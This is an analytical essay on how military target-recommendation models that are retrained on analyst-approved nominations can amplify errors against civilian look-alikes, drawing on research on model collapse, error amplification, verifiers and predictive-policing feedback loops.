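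A linear model with *p* features provably loses the original signal over successive rounds of retraining if each new model learns from *r* examples labelled by its predecessor, with *r* smaller than *p*. With so few examples, each model captures only part of the pattern. If the features are uncorrelated, the average strength of the original signal after *g* rounds is (*r*/*p*)^*g* times its initial strength. With 500 examples per round and 1,000 features, less than 0.1% remains after ten rounds.

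If the labelling adds no random noise of its own, screening eventually does no better than picking features at random. If three of the 1,000 features matter and developers keep 50, the chance that they keep all three is then about 1 in 8,500. When features are correlated, irrelevant ones can even score higher than relevant ones, and a larger sample does not correct that.

Zhang and Chen also ran an experiment on a public riboflavin dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 gene-expression measurements for each. They repeatedly relabelled the training data with a model and applied three screening methods, over 100 splits of the data. The selected features drifted away from those that the same methods chose with real labels. Even with the real labels restored, a new model trained on the drifted selection predicted held-out data less well because features were missing.

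Keeping real labels for half the observations generally reduced the damage. Accumulating the data also helped, though it preserved the original selection less reliably for one of the three methods.

This result applies to targeting only if features are plentiful and examples scarce. The theorem for retraining on the newest batch alone requires fewer examples than features, so it would not cover an army that stores thousands of rulings on 40 features. Developers who obtain correct labels can also reverse the loss by repeating the screening, but only if the army still records the discarded feature, such as delivery times.

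### A relative of model collapse

Wyllie and colleagues reserve the term "model collapse" for generative models, while Zhang and Chen also apply it to predictive models that degrade because of recursive labels. The broader usage covers self-labelling, since those labels are also a model's output.

The approval loop is better described as similar to model collapse than as a case of it, because only some of the results about generators apply. The random loss of rare inputs does not apply as long as the inputs are collected from the world rather than generated by a model. The linear-regression proof by Gerstgrasser and colleagues is more relevant, because in it only the labels come from earlier models. It suggests that an army would do much better to add new records to its old ones than to replace them. The finding that repeatedly removing the same part of the data does lasting damage also has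 a counterpart, since a fixed threshold keeps the same kinds of people out of the file every time.

The damage should also be easier to repair than in a generator, because the baker is still in the footage and anyone who finds out what he does can correct his label.

For a target recommender, premise 1 should therefore say that a classifier retrained mostly on its own labels can lose the distinction between similar cases even though both kinds keep arriving. The image experiments support this, but the size of the loss varied greatly. The share of dogs barely changed, while most of the men disappeared from the predictions about cooking and similar activities. The main difference was how far the first model's predictions had already departed from its training data.

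## How approved errors become training labels

In the self-labelling experiments, no person checked a model's answers before the next model learned from them. In the approval loop, an analyst checks the model's nominations, but according to premise 3 her approvals add little to what the scores already contained. How much they add depends on her catch rate, the share of wrong nominations she rejects. What the next model learns also depends on whether the army keeps her rejections.

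### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented. An army's training file holds 100 records of civilians who share the baker's features, and many more such people live in the city. Earlier mistakes left 20 of the records labelled "target". The model's score for anyone with these features is the share of such records labelled "target", so it starts at 20%. The system nominates anyone who scores 15% or more.

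In each round the system nominates 50 more of these people, all of them civilians. An analyst who catches 30% of these errors rejects 15 nominations and approves 35, and the army adds her rulings to the file and retrains the model. After four rounds, 160 of the 300 records are labeled "target" and the score is 53%. If the army stores only her approvals, 160 of the 240 records are labeled "target" and the score is 67%.

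If all 200 new records had been labeled correctly, the share would have been 20 out of 300, or 7%. But the army would never have collected that many records, because the score would have fallen to 13% after one round and the nominations would have stopped.

| Catch rate and storage | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, rejections stored | 20% | 37% | 45% | 50% | 53% |
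| 30%, approvals only | 20% | 41% | 53% | 61% | 67% |
| 90%, rejections stored | 20% | 17% | 15% | 14% | no nominations |
| 90%, approvals only | 20% | 24% | 27% | 30% | 33% |

An analyst who catches 90% of the errors approves only five civilians per round. If the army stores her rejections, the score falls to 35 out of 250, or 14%, after three rounds, and the nominations stop. If it discards them, the same 15 wrong approvals raise the score to 35 out of 115, or 30%, and the nominations continue.

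### When the loop repairs itself

Let *c* be the catch rate and *t* the threshold. Each round adds 50 records, and 50(1 − *c*) of them carry the label "target". If the army stores rejections, the score after *n* rounds is

(20 + 50(1 − *c*)*n*) / (100 + 50*n*).

This is a weighted average of the starting score, 20%, and the share of errors the analyst misses, 1 − *c*. The second part gains weight with every round, so the score moves steadily towards 1 − *c*. It can fall below the threshold only if 1 − *c* is below the threshold, which means

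*c* > 1 − *t*.

With a threshold of 15%, the analyst has to catch more than 85% of the wrong nominations. If the analyst caught 30% of them, the score would eventually approach 70%.

Repair is slow when an analyst only just meets the condition. With a catch rate of 86%, it takes 11 rounds, during which she approves 77 civilians as targets. A perfect analyst needs one round and approves no civilians.

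If the army discards rejections, every new record is labeled "target", so no catch rate can lower the score. Even a perfect analyst would leave the score at 20% and have another 50 bakers to review in the next round.

The required catch rate depends heavily on the threshold. Christo's was seven out of ten, and if a score of seven meant a 70% chance of being a fighter, a catch rate just above 30% would be enough. A system with that threshold would also never have nominated people who score 20%. The danger is greatest for an army that sets a low threshold because it wants to miss few fighters. The danger also grows if some people with these features are fighters. If fighters made up 5% of the nominations and the analyst approved them all, she would have to catch almost 90% of the wrong nominations to bring the score below 15%.

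Replacing old data was the worse option for generative models, but here it speeds up both damage and repair. If an army trained only on the newest round, its score after one round would be 70% with the weaker analyst and 10% with the better one.

The example is much simpler than a real system. A real model does not compute one share for one group, and a wrong label on a baker can also raise the scores of people who share only some of his features. The analyst's catch rate may change as she gets to know the system. The file is also only partly corrected, because it still lists 14% of these civilians as targets when the nominations stop, and no new records arrive to fix the remaining errors.

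### The intensive-care experiment

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) is the published experiment closest to this loop. It simulates a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, and the doctors believe it and give him painkillers instead of treatment. He then dies, and the hospital records a death that seems to confirm the prediction. In this simulation, only false positives (wrong predictions of death) change labels, because a patient who would die regardless of treatment still dies if the model predicts survival.

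The simulation used the records of 31,269 patients from a Boston hospital, about 10% of whom had died. In each round, the current model made predictions for a new batch of patients. If it wrongly predicted death, the simulation stored the label "died" with a probability called trust and the true label otherwise. Trust is one minus the catch rate, so at full trust every wrong prediction of death was stored as a label. All other patients kept their true labels. After updating the model, the simulation chose a new threshold to keep the false positive rate, measured on the stored labels, at 20%.

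Under full trust, the model's false positive rate on separate test patients with correct labels kept rising, but its AUC (area under the curve) stayed stable over about 50 updates. The model in this test was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. AUC, the usual accuracy measure for such models, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

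AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If everyone in Christo's town gained one point, the order and the AUC would stay the same, but everyone who had scored six would now reach the threshold. Developers could in principle raise the threshold to compensate, but in the simulation they could not find the right one because the stored labels counted some survivors as deaths.

The problem does sometimes lower AUC, as it did for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Without feedback, a random forest that Adam and colleagues updated every year did much better than one trained on the earliest records and never updated, but with feedback, the updated model did worse.

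They also compared several ways of updating a logistic regression:

| Update method | Effect on the false positive rate |
|---|---|
| One small adjustment, using only the newest batch | Largest increase |
| Full retraining on the past year only | Among the largest increases |
| One small adjustment per round, using all data collected since deployment | Sharp increase at first, then close to full retraining on all data |
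| One small adjustment per round, using all data including the original training set | Among the smallest increases |
| Full retraining on all data including the original training set | Among the smallest increases |

Earlier research on data from the same hospital recommended retraining models on the past year's data, because models retrained this way adapted fastest when the hospital changed its record system. An army fighting an enemy that changes its habits would have a similar reason to prefer recent data, and would face the same risk.

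Less trusting doctors slowed the increase. Adam and colleagues simulated doctors who followed the model 50% to 90% of the time and otherwise used their own judgement, which also produced some false positives. The doctors' own error rate mattered much less than the model's. If a doctor's errors are independent of the model's, a doctor who follows the model half the time and wrongly expects death for 20% of survivors catches 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, of the model's errors. Even the most careful simulated doctor would catch only about half of them.

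In another version, trust fell whenever the model's false positive rate rose on the original, uncorrupted data. This helped with one type of model but not with random forests. Their threshold rose so quickly that they produced fewer false positives on the original data, so trust went up. An analyst who judged a target recommender by its results on old test cases could make the same mistake.

Adam and colleagues describe their study as a worst-case analysis. It is good evidence that the mechanism works, but weak evidence about how fast it would work with real reviewers.

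### What the follow-up added

The same researchers named the effect error amplification in a second study, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022). They used the hospital records again, together with public datasets on income and credit risk. In most of the experiments, every false positive became a training label.

One exception was a comparison between a model that started with a 20% false positive rate and had half its errors corrected at random, and a model that started at 10% and had none corrected. Both added about the same number of wrong labels at the first update, but the corrected model deteriorated considerably less. The second model's stricter threshold had removed only borderline errors, whereas random correction also removed some that the model was confident about. A reviewer can therefore do more good than a stricter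 threshold that leaves the same number of initial errors, as long as she also rejects some of the errors the model is confident about.

Larger models were more vulnerable when the starting false positive rate was 20%. A network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, although it did better when the labels were clean. At a starting rate of 10%, model size made no clear difference. Large networks can fit wrong labels more closely, so an army that chose the most accurate model at launch could end up with the one that degrades fastest.

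Retraining frequency made no significant difference if developers kept all the data, including a large enough original set. When they used a sliding window of recent data, more frequent retraining made the damage worse.

These errors are also harder to find than random ones, because they follow the model's own pattern. On the credit data, none of the automated methods that Adam and colleagues tested for finding wrong labels did better than chance. The most effective remedy they compared on the hospital records was to drop every new record that the model had flagged as positive, which would remove every record from a file of approved nominations.

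A model can still benefit from learning from its own answers. *Self-Updating Models with Error Remediation* (2020), a paper from a military AI conference, describes a deployed model that retrains on a selection of its own predictions and tries to correct wrong labels. Such models generally did better on unfamiliar data than models that never updated. Such a gain is most plausible when the original training set was small and new data add a lot. The method also depends on choosing predictions carefully, which an army would not be doing if it stored whatever its analysts approved.

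### When correct predictions spoil the labels

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, object that earlier work on such loops unrealistically assumed that doctors neglect patients and rigidly obey wrong predictions. They studied what happens when doctors act on correct predictions instead. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a patient is likely to die, doctors intervene, and he survives. The hospital's records then label a very ill patient "survived", and the next model trained on them learns that his symptoms are less dangerous than they are.

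They simulated this with data on 130,000 patients from two hospital systems, in Boston and New York. In one simulation, a model predicted deaths in the Boston data, with its threshold set to catch 90% of them. Only 5% of its correct warnings saved a patient. After one retraining, its AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 for a model whose warnings nobody had acted on. Its false positive rate, the share of survivors it wrongly flagged, was 73% instead of 56%. Performance roughly levelled off after two or three rounds of retraining, and the New York data showed similar trends.

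This was a preprint, but the findings later appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, according to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*. The effect also has a theoretical basis. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) shows that a new score can be badly calibrated if it replaces one that already influences treatment. Performance may even worsen when the fitting methods improve.

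The size of the effect is less certain. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, examined CHARTwatch, a model that has warned of deteriorating patients at a Toronto hospital since 2020. They followed 100 consecutive alerts and used the results to simulate retraining. In the simulations closest to what they observed, about 10% of the patients at risk survived because of an alert. Each retraining lowered AUC by less than 2%, though the losses added up. Vaid and colleagues found a much larger loss with half as many saved patients, so their figures may not be typical.

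Their mechanism has no close military counterpart, because an air strike does not turn a fighter into a civilian. Their finding that the false positive rate can change much more than AUC is more useful for targeting.

### Where an army differs from a hospital

Every intensive-care patient leaves a record, whatever the model predicted, so each batch in the simulations by Adam and colleagues contained many survivors whose correct labels diluted the wrong ones. An army that stores only nominations has no such dilution. If the army in the invented town approved every nomination and stored only those, 71% of its labels would be wrong, compared with only 2% if it also recorded everyone else correctly.

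The rarity of fighters adds to this. Adam and colleagues point out that a 1% false positive rate corrupts 0.99% of all records when 99% of cases are negative, but only 0.01% when 1% are. The negatives are the surviving patients in their hospital data, about 90% of the total, and the civilians in the invented town, 99% of the adults.

However, an army can still correct a wrong label on the baker, whereas the patient who received only painkillers really did die, and nobody can find out whether treatment would have saved him. Armies may or may not look for evidence of such mistakes.

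The number of look-alikes is also limited. The constructed example used 200 new civilians in four rounds, and a small town might not have that many people with the baker's features. There could be enough in a large city or over a long war.

### How many errors do reviewers catch?

The best military evidence comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young members of the public from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most trials they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer.

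On the easier images, when the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. The participants who did not switch appear to include those who had already made the same mistake as the AI, so the remaining 92% and 82% probably overstate how often each group caught the AI's errors.

The practice rounds allow a rough correction. In them, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, barely better than guessing. If they did equally well in the experiment, about 23% of the cadets already agreed with the wrong advice and another 8% switched to it, so about 69% rejected it. The same calculation gives about 34% for the public. These estimates could easily be off by several points, because the practice rounds had no time limit and participants could improve over time. Both are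 still well below the 85% that the constructed example requires. With the cadets' estimated catch rate, the score would approach 31%, so the loop would repair itself only if the threshold were above that.

Real analysts could do better, because they may have more than ten seconds, more experience and other sources of information. They could also do worse. Kahn and colleagues asked participants for their own answer before showing them any advice, whereas Christo's analyst began with the system's conclusion. The cadets also switched more often when the advice came from a source described as extensively tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6%), which is how an army would probably describe a system in service. Press reports that operators of real systems approved nominations within seconds are disputed.

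*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) examined a situation closer to the baker's case. Participants had to identify people in uncertain images as enemy combatants or civilians and decide whether to kill them. They reversed their identifications when a robot disagreed, even though it disagreed at random and so gave them no information.

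Other evidence suggests that reviewers can improve on a model. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (2024) examines a loop in which people make decisions with a model's help and those decisions train the next model. Participants in its experiment had to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. They improved on the model's suggestions at many levels of model quality, and paying them for better answers had no measurable effect. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on predictions that influence what they predict, notes that such a loop can settle at a stable point, but some stable points are worse than others.

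The experiment tests premise 3 under favourable conditions, because a participant can add up the weights and values herself and see whether her selection beats the model's. Christo's analyst had no comparable way to check whether he was a fighter.

How much information an approval adds depends on the analyst's catch rate, *c*, which is the share of nominated civilians she rejects. If she approves every real fighter, her approval multiplies the odds that a nominee is a fighter by 1/(1 − *c*). In the invented town, 29% of the nominees were fighters. Among those she approves, fighters make up 37% at a catch rate of 30%, about 57% at a catch rate of 69%, and 80% at a catch rate of 90%.

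Premise 3 is therefore roughly right about a careless analyst but wrong about a good one. The argument can hold without it, because the loop can get worse even when approvals contain useful information. If rejections are stored, the loop gets worse whenever the catch rate is too low for the threshold. If they are discarded, it gets worse at any catch rate below 100%, because the file records every approved nominee as a certain target. Even at a catch rate of 90%, one in five approved nominees would be a civilian.

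## Whether human approval filters out errors or narrows the data

One objection to the argument is that human approval is a check on the model's nominations. If the analyst removes enough of the errors, the remaining records might be good training data, perhaps better than any the model could have labelled alone.

### How good the check has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, give this reply its best support. Their set-up is close to a target recommender: the inputs are real, a model supplies the labels, and a verifier decides which examples the next model learns from. The first model gets a share *p* of the labels wrong. The verifier keeps a correct label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. Given unlimited data, the next model matches the best possible classifier if

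*p* < 1/(1 + ψ/φ),

and learns the exact opposite of the truth if *p* is above that value. Rearranging gives *p*ψ < (1 − *p*)φ, which simply means that the correct labels in the checked file must outnumber the wrong ones.

That is a low bar. In the invented town, 198 of the 278 nominees were civilians. An analyst who approved all 80 fighters would need to catch about 60% of the civilians for fighters to be the majority of those approved. Rough estimates from the aircraft experiment suggest that the West Point cadets would manage this and the members of the public would not. The constructed example with the bakers required a catch rate of 85% because the system there nominated anyone with a score of 15%, whereas the classifier in the theorem picks whichever label is more likely. The comparison is loose, since the theorem also assumes that both classes are equally common and that the verifier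 checks both labels. An analyst who sees only nominations checks only the label "target".

Feng and colleagues tested the idea by training a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices. A new model trained on ten million of the first model's unchecked answers did worse than the first, despite having 50 times as many examples. When a perfect verifier removed the wrong answers, accuracy nearly doubled. The new models began to beat the first when the verifier kept every correct answer and about half of the wrong ones.

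The check had to add information that the model lacked. When the transformer produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was right 60% of the time, but the one it rated most probable was right only 19% of the time. Being better at the task did not necessarily make a model good at selecting, either. In a test on news summaries, Feng and colleagues used Llama-3, the better summariser, to select among summaries written by Llama-2, and the resulting model was about as good as one trained on a random selection. An experienced analyst could likewise be a poor filter if she doesn't notice the particular mistakes her system makes.

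Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, reach a similarly encouraging result for models that predict a number. Their model adds random noise to its answers, and a verifier accepts an answer only if it lies within a set tolerance of the truth. When the noise happens to cancel the model's own mistake, the accepted answer is better than the model's usual one, and the next model learns from it.

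If the tolerance is small enough compared with the noise, repeated rounds shrink the original error geometrically, down to a small remainder that depends on the batch size. Under the bound, a tolerance half as large as the noise would cut the original squared error to 1/72 of its previous value in each round, if that ratio is small enough for the theorem to apply.

A target recommender normally has no such noise. It gives the same row the same score every time, so an analyst can only keep or reject its one answer about the baker. When Sheen and Zhou make the noise small, the check tends to keep cases that the old model already predicted well, and the inherited error stays at about its original size. This result somewhat understates what the analyst can contribute, because with only two labels a rejection reveals the right answer, and the next model can learn from the rejection if the army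 stores it.

### What the verifier has to know

Sheen and Zhou assume an oracle, a verifier that checks every answer against the truth. Analysts who review target nominations don't have one, and if they did, they would have little need for the recommender.

Another experiment used human judgements instead of the oracle. A model rated how similar two sentences were, and the check compared its rating with a person's. Error was lowest at an intermediate tolerance, not the strictest, perhaps partly because the human ratings were noisy.

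Feng and colleagues allow the verifier to make mistakes, but they describe those mistakes with one pair of rates for the whole dataset. They also assume that any two members of a class are about equally similar, so their model can't represent a civilian, such as a baker, who resembles the enemy's couriers more than he resembles other civilians.

In a real file, most labels for a small group of people who resemble targets could be wrong without affecting overall accuracy much. Suppose 950 of 1,000 checked labels are correct, but the file lists 20 of its 30 bakers as targets. A model that can recognise bakers will still learn to nominate them, even though correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. The outcome for these look-alikes depends on the analyst's catch rate for them, which could be far below her average.

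### A verifier with a partial view

A check can also do harm by removing valid examples. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, consider organisations such as hospitals and banks that cannot pool their records. Each one judges generated data against its own records, which cover only part of the full range of cases, and tends to discard good examples from outside that part.

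In Qiao and colleagues' mathematical model, the data follow a bell curve, possibly in many dimensions. In each round, the current model generates new examples, and the verifier keeps a fixed share of them, those nearest to a fixed ideal. The next model trains on these and on all earlier data, including the original. They prove that the average moves to the ideal and the variance falls to zero.

Accumulating data normally prevents this narrowing. Without selection, a model that accumulates 100 examples per round keeps about 98% of its original variance on average, however long the process runs. Selection removes that protection because each new batch is narrower than the data that produced it, and the original data make up a shrinking share of the accumulated data.

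A simplified case shows how fast this happens. Suppose that the ideal is the average itself, the verifier keeps the nearest half of the examples, and the samples are so large that chance plays no part. The selected half has only 14% of the variance of the whole. In round *t*, the new batch makes up 1/(*t* + 1) of the file, so the round multiplies the variance by

(*t* + 0.14)/(*t* + 1).

After one round, 57% of the variance is left. After ten rounds it is 14%, and after 100 rounds 2%, so most of the loss comes early. The variance falls roughly as *t*^(−0.86), where *t* is the number of rounds, so running ten times as many rounds leaves about a seventh as much. This is a power law, the pattern that Qiao and colleagues prove in general.

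The results of the image experiments are more mixed than the theorem's. Qiao and colleagues started with a generator trained on 50,000 photographs of ten kinds of object. In each round they generated four times as many images as they needed and kept a quarter. When they kept the images closest to the centre of a reference set that contained only aeroplanes, aeroplanes quickly crowded out the other nine classes. The test was harsher than the theorem's setting in one respect, because the accumulated pool did not include the original photographs.

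Qiao and colleagues also tried reference sets that were lopsided but less extreme. After ten rounds on the same kinds of object, two of three standard selection methods produced worse images than random selection, and the third produced slightly better ones. All three covered less of the variety in the real photographs than random selection did. But on photographs of faces, all three beat random selection on both image quality and variety. The researchers suggest that faces are so alike in structure that even a biased reference set captures their basic features. A target list that mixes radar stations, vehicles and people is much less uniform than a set of faces.

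### Preference has a similar effect

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) found a related narrowing when people simply choose the outputs they prefer. Their example is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. Users pick a favourite, and the favourites end up in datasets that can train later models.

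Ferbach and colleagues give every output a reward, a number for how much people like it. If each model trains only on the outputs people choose, the average reward rises to the highest level available at the start, and its variance vanishes. Even a weak preference has this effect. If two kinds of output start out equally common, and people choosing among very many options favour one kind by 10%, its odds against the other grow by 10% each round and reach 117 to 1 after 50 rounds.

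Selection can make some kinds of output more common even when the person selecting has no preference among kinds. In one experiment, Ferbach and colleagues favoured images that a classifier was confident about, whichever of ten classes they belonged to. The classes were equally common at first but became increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. An analyst who approves high scores more readily than borderline ones could skew the mix of target types in her file in the same way.

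Real data can stop the drift if its share stays constant. When people choose among four options, Ferbach and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the chosen examples make up less than a quarter of each training set. This is consistent with Qiao and colleagues' result, in which the share of original data shrinks. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that real data pulled the images back towards the original mix, but a limited amount was not enough when an attacker had manipulated the choices.

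### Would an analyst narrow the file?

Suppose most of the fighters in a town organise by phone, while a few carry messages by hand. The system nominates one of the messengers because cameras recorded him near a base. An analyst with three minutes and a file of past targets may reject him because he doesn't resemble any of them. If she does this regularly, she is selecting the nominees closest to an ideal, much as in the theorem of Qiao and colleagues. No public evidence appears to exist on how often targeting analysts reason this way.

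The theorem's assumption that the verifier keeps a fixed share of the examples in every round, however similar they have become, fits less well. An analyst with a quota might do that, but one without a quota can approve everybody who meets her criterion. In that case, the result by Ferbach and colleagues is the better guide: the cases she doesn't favour disappear, but variety survives among those she favours equally. The file would shrink to the kinds of target she recognises, and there could be many of those.

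Her ideal can also change. If a prisoner explains how the messengers work, she may start approving them as targets, which would make the file more varied. Both theorems are about generators, so they apply only to the army's record of what a target looks like, not to the people its cameras see.

Human approval therefore plausibly narrows the range of targets on file, at least where analysts judge nominations by how closely they resemble earlier ones. A collapse to a single type of target is much less likely.

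### Targets that nobody reviews

Even an analyst without such a leaning can rule only on the nominations she receives. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) uses an urn model to study the same problem in software that sends police patrols to places where earlier patrols found crime.

Imagine an urn with ten red balls for a northern district and ten blue balls for a southern one. The police draw a ball, patrol the matching district and put the ball back. If the patrol discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The balls stand for the crime records, and the draw stands for the software's choice of where to send the patrol.

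Now suppose that a patrol discovers a crime on 60% of its visits to the north and 40% of its visits to the south. An accurate record would be 60% red. But the north gains twice over, because its patrols find more crime and every discovery brings it more patrols. If the red share is *s*, the average patrol adds

0.6*s* red balls and 0.4(1 − *s*) blue balls.

The number of blue balls therefore grows only as the two-thirds power of the number of red ones. When the urn holds 10,000 red balls, after about 19,000 patrols, it typically holds only about 1,000 blue ones. The south then has 9% of the records, although its patrols are two-thirds as likely to find a crime. Its share keeps falling towards zero.

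If the two districts have the same crime rate, neither district's color takes over the urn completely, but the mix doesn't settle at the even split that would match those rates either. An urn that starts with six red balls and four blue ones stays at 60% red on average, however many patrols the police send.

Ensign and colleagues found that crimes reported by residents, which reach the police regardless of where they patrol, weaken this loop but do not remove it. They propose correcting for how often the police visit each district. In the urn model, the police could add a ball after a discovery only with a probability equal to the other district's share of the balls. This cancels the effect of the extra visits, and the urn settles at the correct 60%.

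A target recommender with a fixed threshold is harder to correct. The southern district always has some chance of a patrol, but a person below the threshold has no chance of a nomination, so there is no discovery to which a correction could give more weight.

In the invented town, the system nominates 80 of the 100 fighters. Suppose the 20 it misses are the messengers, who leave their phones at home. A perfect analyst would reject every civilian and approve every fighter she saw. The file would then contain 80 confirmed fighters, all of them phone users. A model trained on it could give more weight to phone calls. Fighters who call only occasionally and had barely reached the threshold might then fall below it, making the next file even narrower. If the system were checked against its own file, it would seem to have found every fighter in town, because the file omits the ones it missed.

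An army has something like the residents' reports. It learns about the enemy from prisoners, captured documents and attacks, none of which requires a nomination. A messenger who fires on a patrol, for example, reveals that he is an enemy. How much this helps depends on whether anybody adds such cases to the training file.

### Missed fighters and mislabelled civilians

Losing the messengers from the file leads to false negatives, while listing bakers as targets leads to false positives. A perfect analyst would prevent the false positives but could do nothing about the false negatives, because the messengers are never sent to her for review.

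The theorems about vanishing variance concern the first loss. They are poor evidence that a system will confuse more civilians with fighters, and a narrower range of target profiles could even protect some people. For example, a model that no longer identifies the messengers as targets is less likely to nominate a civilian who carries no phone and delivers parcels by hand.

The baker has no such protection, because his calls to soldiers and trips to the base match the typical fighter on file. A model that gives more weight to calls may therefore raise his score. He would also be at risk if the army responded to a shorter target list by lowering the threshold.

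## Whether civilian look-alikes would be the first distinction lost

Under premise 4, civilian look-alikes are rare cases, and under premise 1, a retrained model loses rare cases first. But the baker's problem is that he resembles the typical fighter on file, which would be true even if bakers were common.

The argument conflates three properties. A case is rare if the training file contains few correctly labelled examples of it. It is close to the decision boundary if a small change in the model would change its classification. It is high-stakes if a wrong answer does serious harm.

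The baker may be rare in the file, close to the boundary between civilian and fighter, and seriously harmful to hit, but these properties often occur separately. A beekeeper who lives alone in the hills and owns no phone is rare in the file but does not resemble a fighter, so a model could lose every record of beekeepers and still pass over him. Taxi drivers who wait outside the base every night are common in the file and close to the boundary. Hitting a hospital would do serious harm whatever score the model gave it.

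The harm an error causes has no effect on the order in which the system loses distinctions unless developers build it into the training. Standard training gives an error about a family home the same weight as an error about an empty truck. Developers can change this, for example by counting one nominated civilian as heavily as ten missed fighters. That would not help a baker whom the file already lists as a target, because the calculation would count him as a correctly identified fighter.

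### Common in the city, rare in the file

Suppose a hypothetical city has 1,000,000 people, of whom 10,000 are fighters. If 2% of the 990,000 civilians resemble fighters in the data, there are 19,800 look-alikes, almost twice the number of fighters. If, for simplicity, all the fighters are assumed to share these features too, 29,800 people fit the profile, and 34% of them are fighters.

The army has enough staff to review 1,000 of these people and picks them at random, which gives about 336 fighters and 664 civilians. An analyst who approves every fighter and catches 30% of the wrong nominations will reject 199 people and approve 801. What the next model learns about the profile depends on which records the army keeps:

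| Records the army stores | Look-alikes on file as civilians | Share of these records labelled "target" |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals only | 0 | 100% |
| Approvals and rejections | 199 | 80% |
| Approvals and rejections, with everyone else entered as a civilian | 19,335 | 3% |

The correct share would be 34%. Look-alikes are absent or scarce under the first two policies and plentiful under the last, although the city is the same. If the army records everyone else as a civilian, it also mislabels 9,664 fighters, and the next model will probably miss more fighters rather than nominate more civilians. How rare look-alikes are in the training data therefore depends largely on how the army keeps its records.

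### How rarity and closeness work together

The more closely a civilian group resembles real targets, the higher it scores and the more likely the system is to nominate its members. Analysts can add wrong labels to the members' records only if the system nominates them. Each wrong label moves the score further when the group is rare, because the model has fewer correct records to offset it.

This example has four groups of civilians and uses the same scoring rule as the earlier bakers example, where a group's score is the share of its records labelled "target" and the threshold is 15%. In each round the system nominates 50 people from every group that scores 15% or more. The analyst catches 30% of these mistaken nominations, and the army stores her rejections.

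| Group | Records at the start | Starting score | Score after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beekeepers | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Night-shift nurses | 1,000 | 14% | 14% |
| Café owners | 1,000 | 16% | 25% |
| Taxi drivers | 50 | 16% | 59% |

The beekeepers are by far the rarest group, but nothing happens to them. The taxi drivers and café owners start with the same score, but the taxi drivers' score rises much faster because there are few taxi driver records to dilute the wrong approvals.

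How fast a group's score moves depends on the ratio of new wrong records to correct ones. If the city had only three taxi drivers, the system could not nominate 50 of them per round, and their score would move more slowly. The most exposed group is therefore one that is common in the city, rare in the file and already above the threshold.

The nurses stay at 14% only because this example scores each group separately. In a real model, wrong approvals of taxi drivers could also raise the score of nurses who pass the base at the same hours, and the nurses need only one more percentage point.

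Random errors also affect close cases first. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, calculate how likely noise is to push a case across a boundary. If the case lies at a distance *d* from the boundary and the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the probability is

1 − Φ(*d*/σ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. With σ = 0.9, a case at a distance of 0.4 crosses 33% of the time, and a case at a distance of 3 crosses about 0.04% of the time. The formula does not include how common the case is.

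The result changes somewhat if errors are larger but less frequent. Zhang and colleagues compare noise on every case with noise twice as large on a random quarter of cases, which has the same overall variance. With the larger, less frequent noise, the near case crosses the threshold only 10% of the time, while the far case crosses 1.2% of the time, almost 30 times as often as before. The mistranslated text message from Christo's phone was an error of this kind. Such errors can affect people far from the threshold, but people near it are still more likely to cross.

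### The order of loss in generated data

Zhang and colleagues also retrained an image generator on small pictures of T-shirts and bags, 20% of them bags. Each round used 72 new real pictures and 56 from the previous model. A fixed classifier counted the bags in the output and how many of them were typical, meaning that it scored them at least as highly as the median real bag it had recognised. In one version, the researchers added noise to the compressed codes behind the model's own pictures before returning them to the training data.

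After six rounds with noise, the classifier still labelled more than 20% of the output as bags, but typical bags had fallen to 57% of their share in the real data. Without noise, they fell to 82%. The noise turned some T-shirts into pictures that the classifier took for bags and also made typical bags less typical, and these two effects masked each other in the total.

The loss occurred even though 56% of each training set was new, real data. Typical bags ended below half their real share in about 35% of the runs with noise, compared with 9% of the runs without it.

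This supports only part of the argument about targeting, because a target recommender does not generate its own inputs. The experiment also covers only one pair of classes, and a 20% share is not very rare. It is relevant to monitoring because a stable count for a group can hide a change within the group. If the system started to nominate bakers near enemy bases but passed over more fighters there, an army that tracked only the total number of people passed over near those bases might not notice the change.

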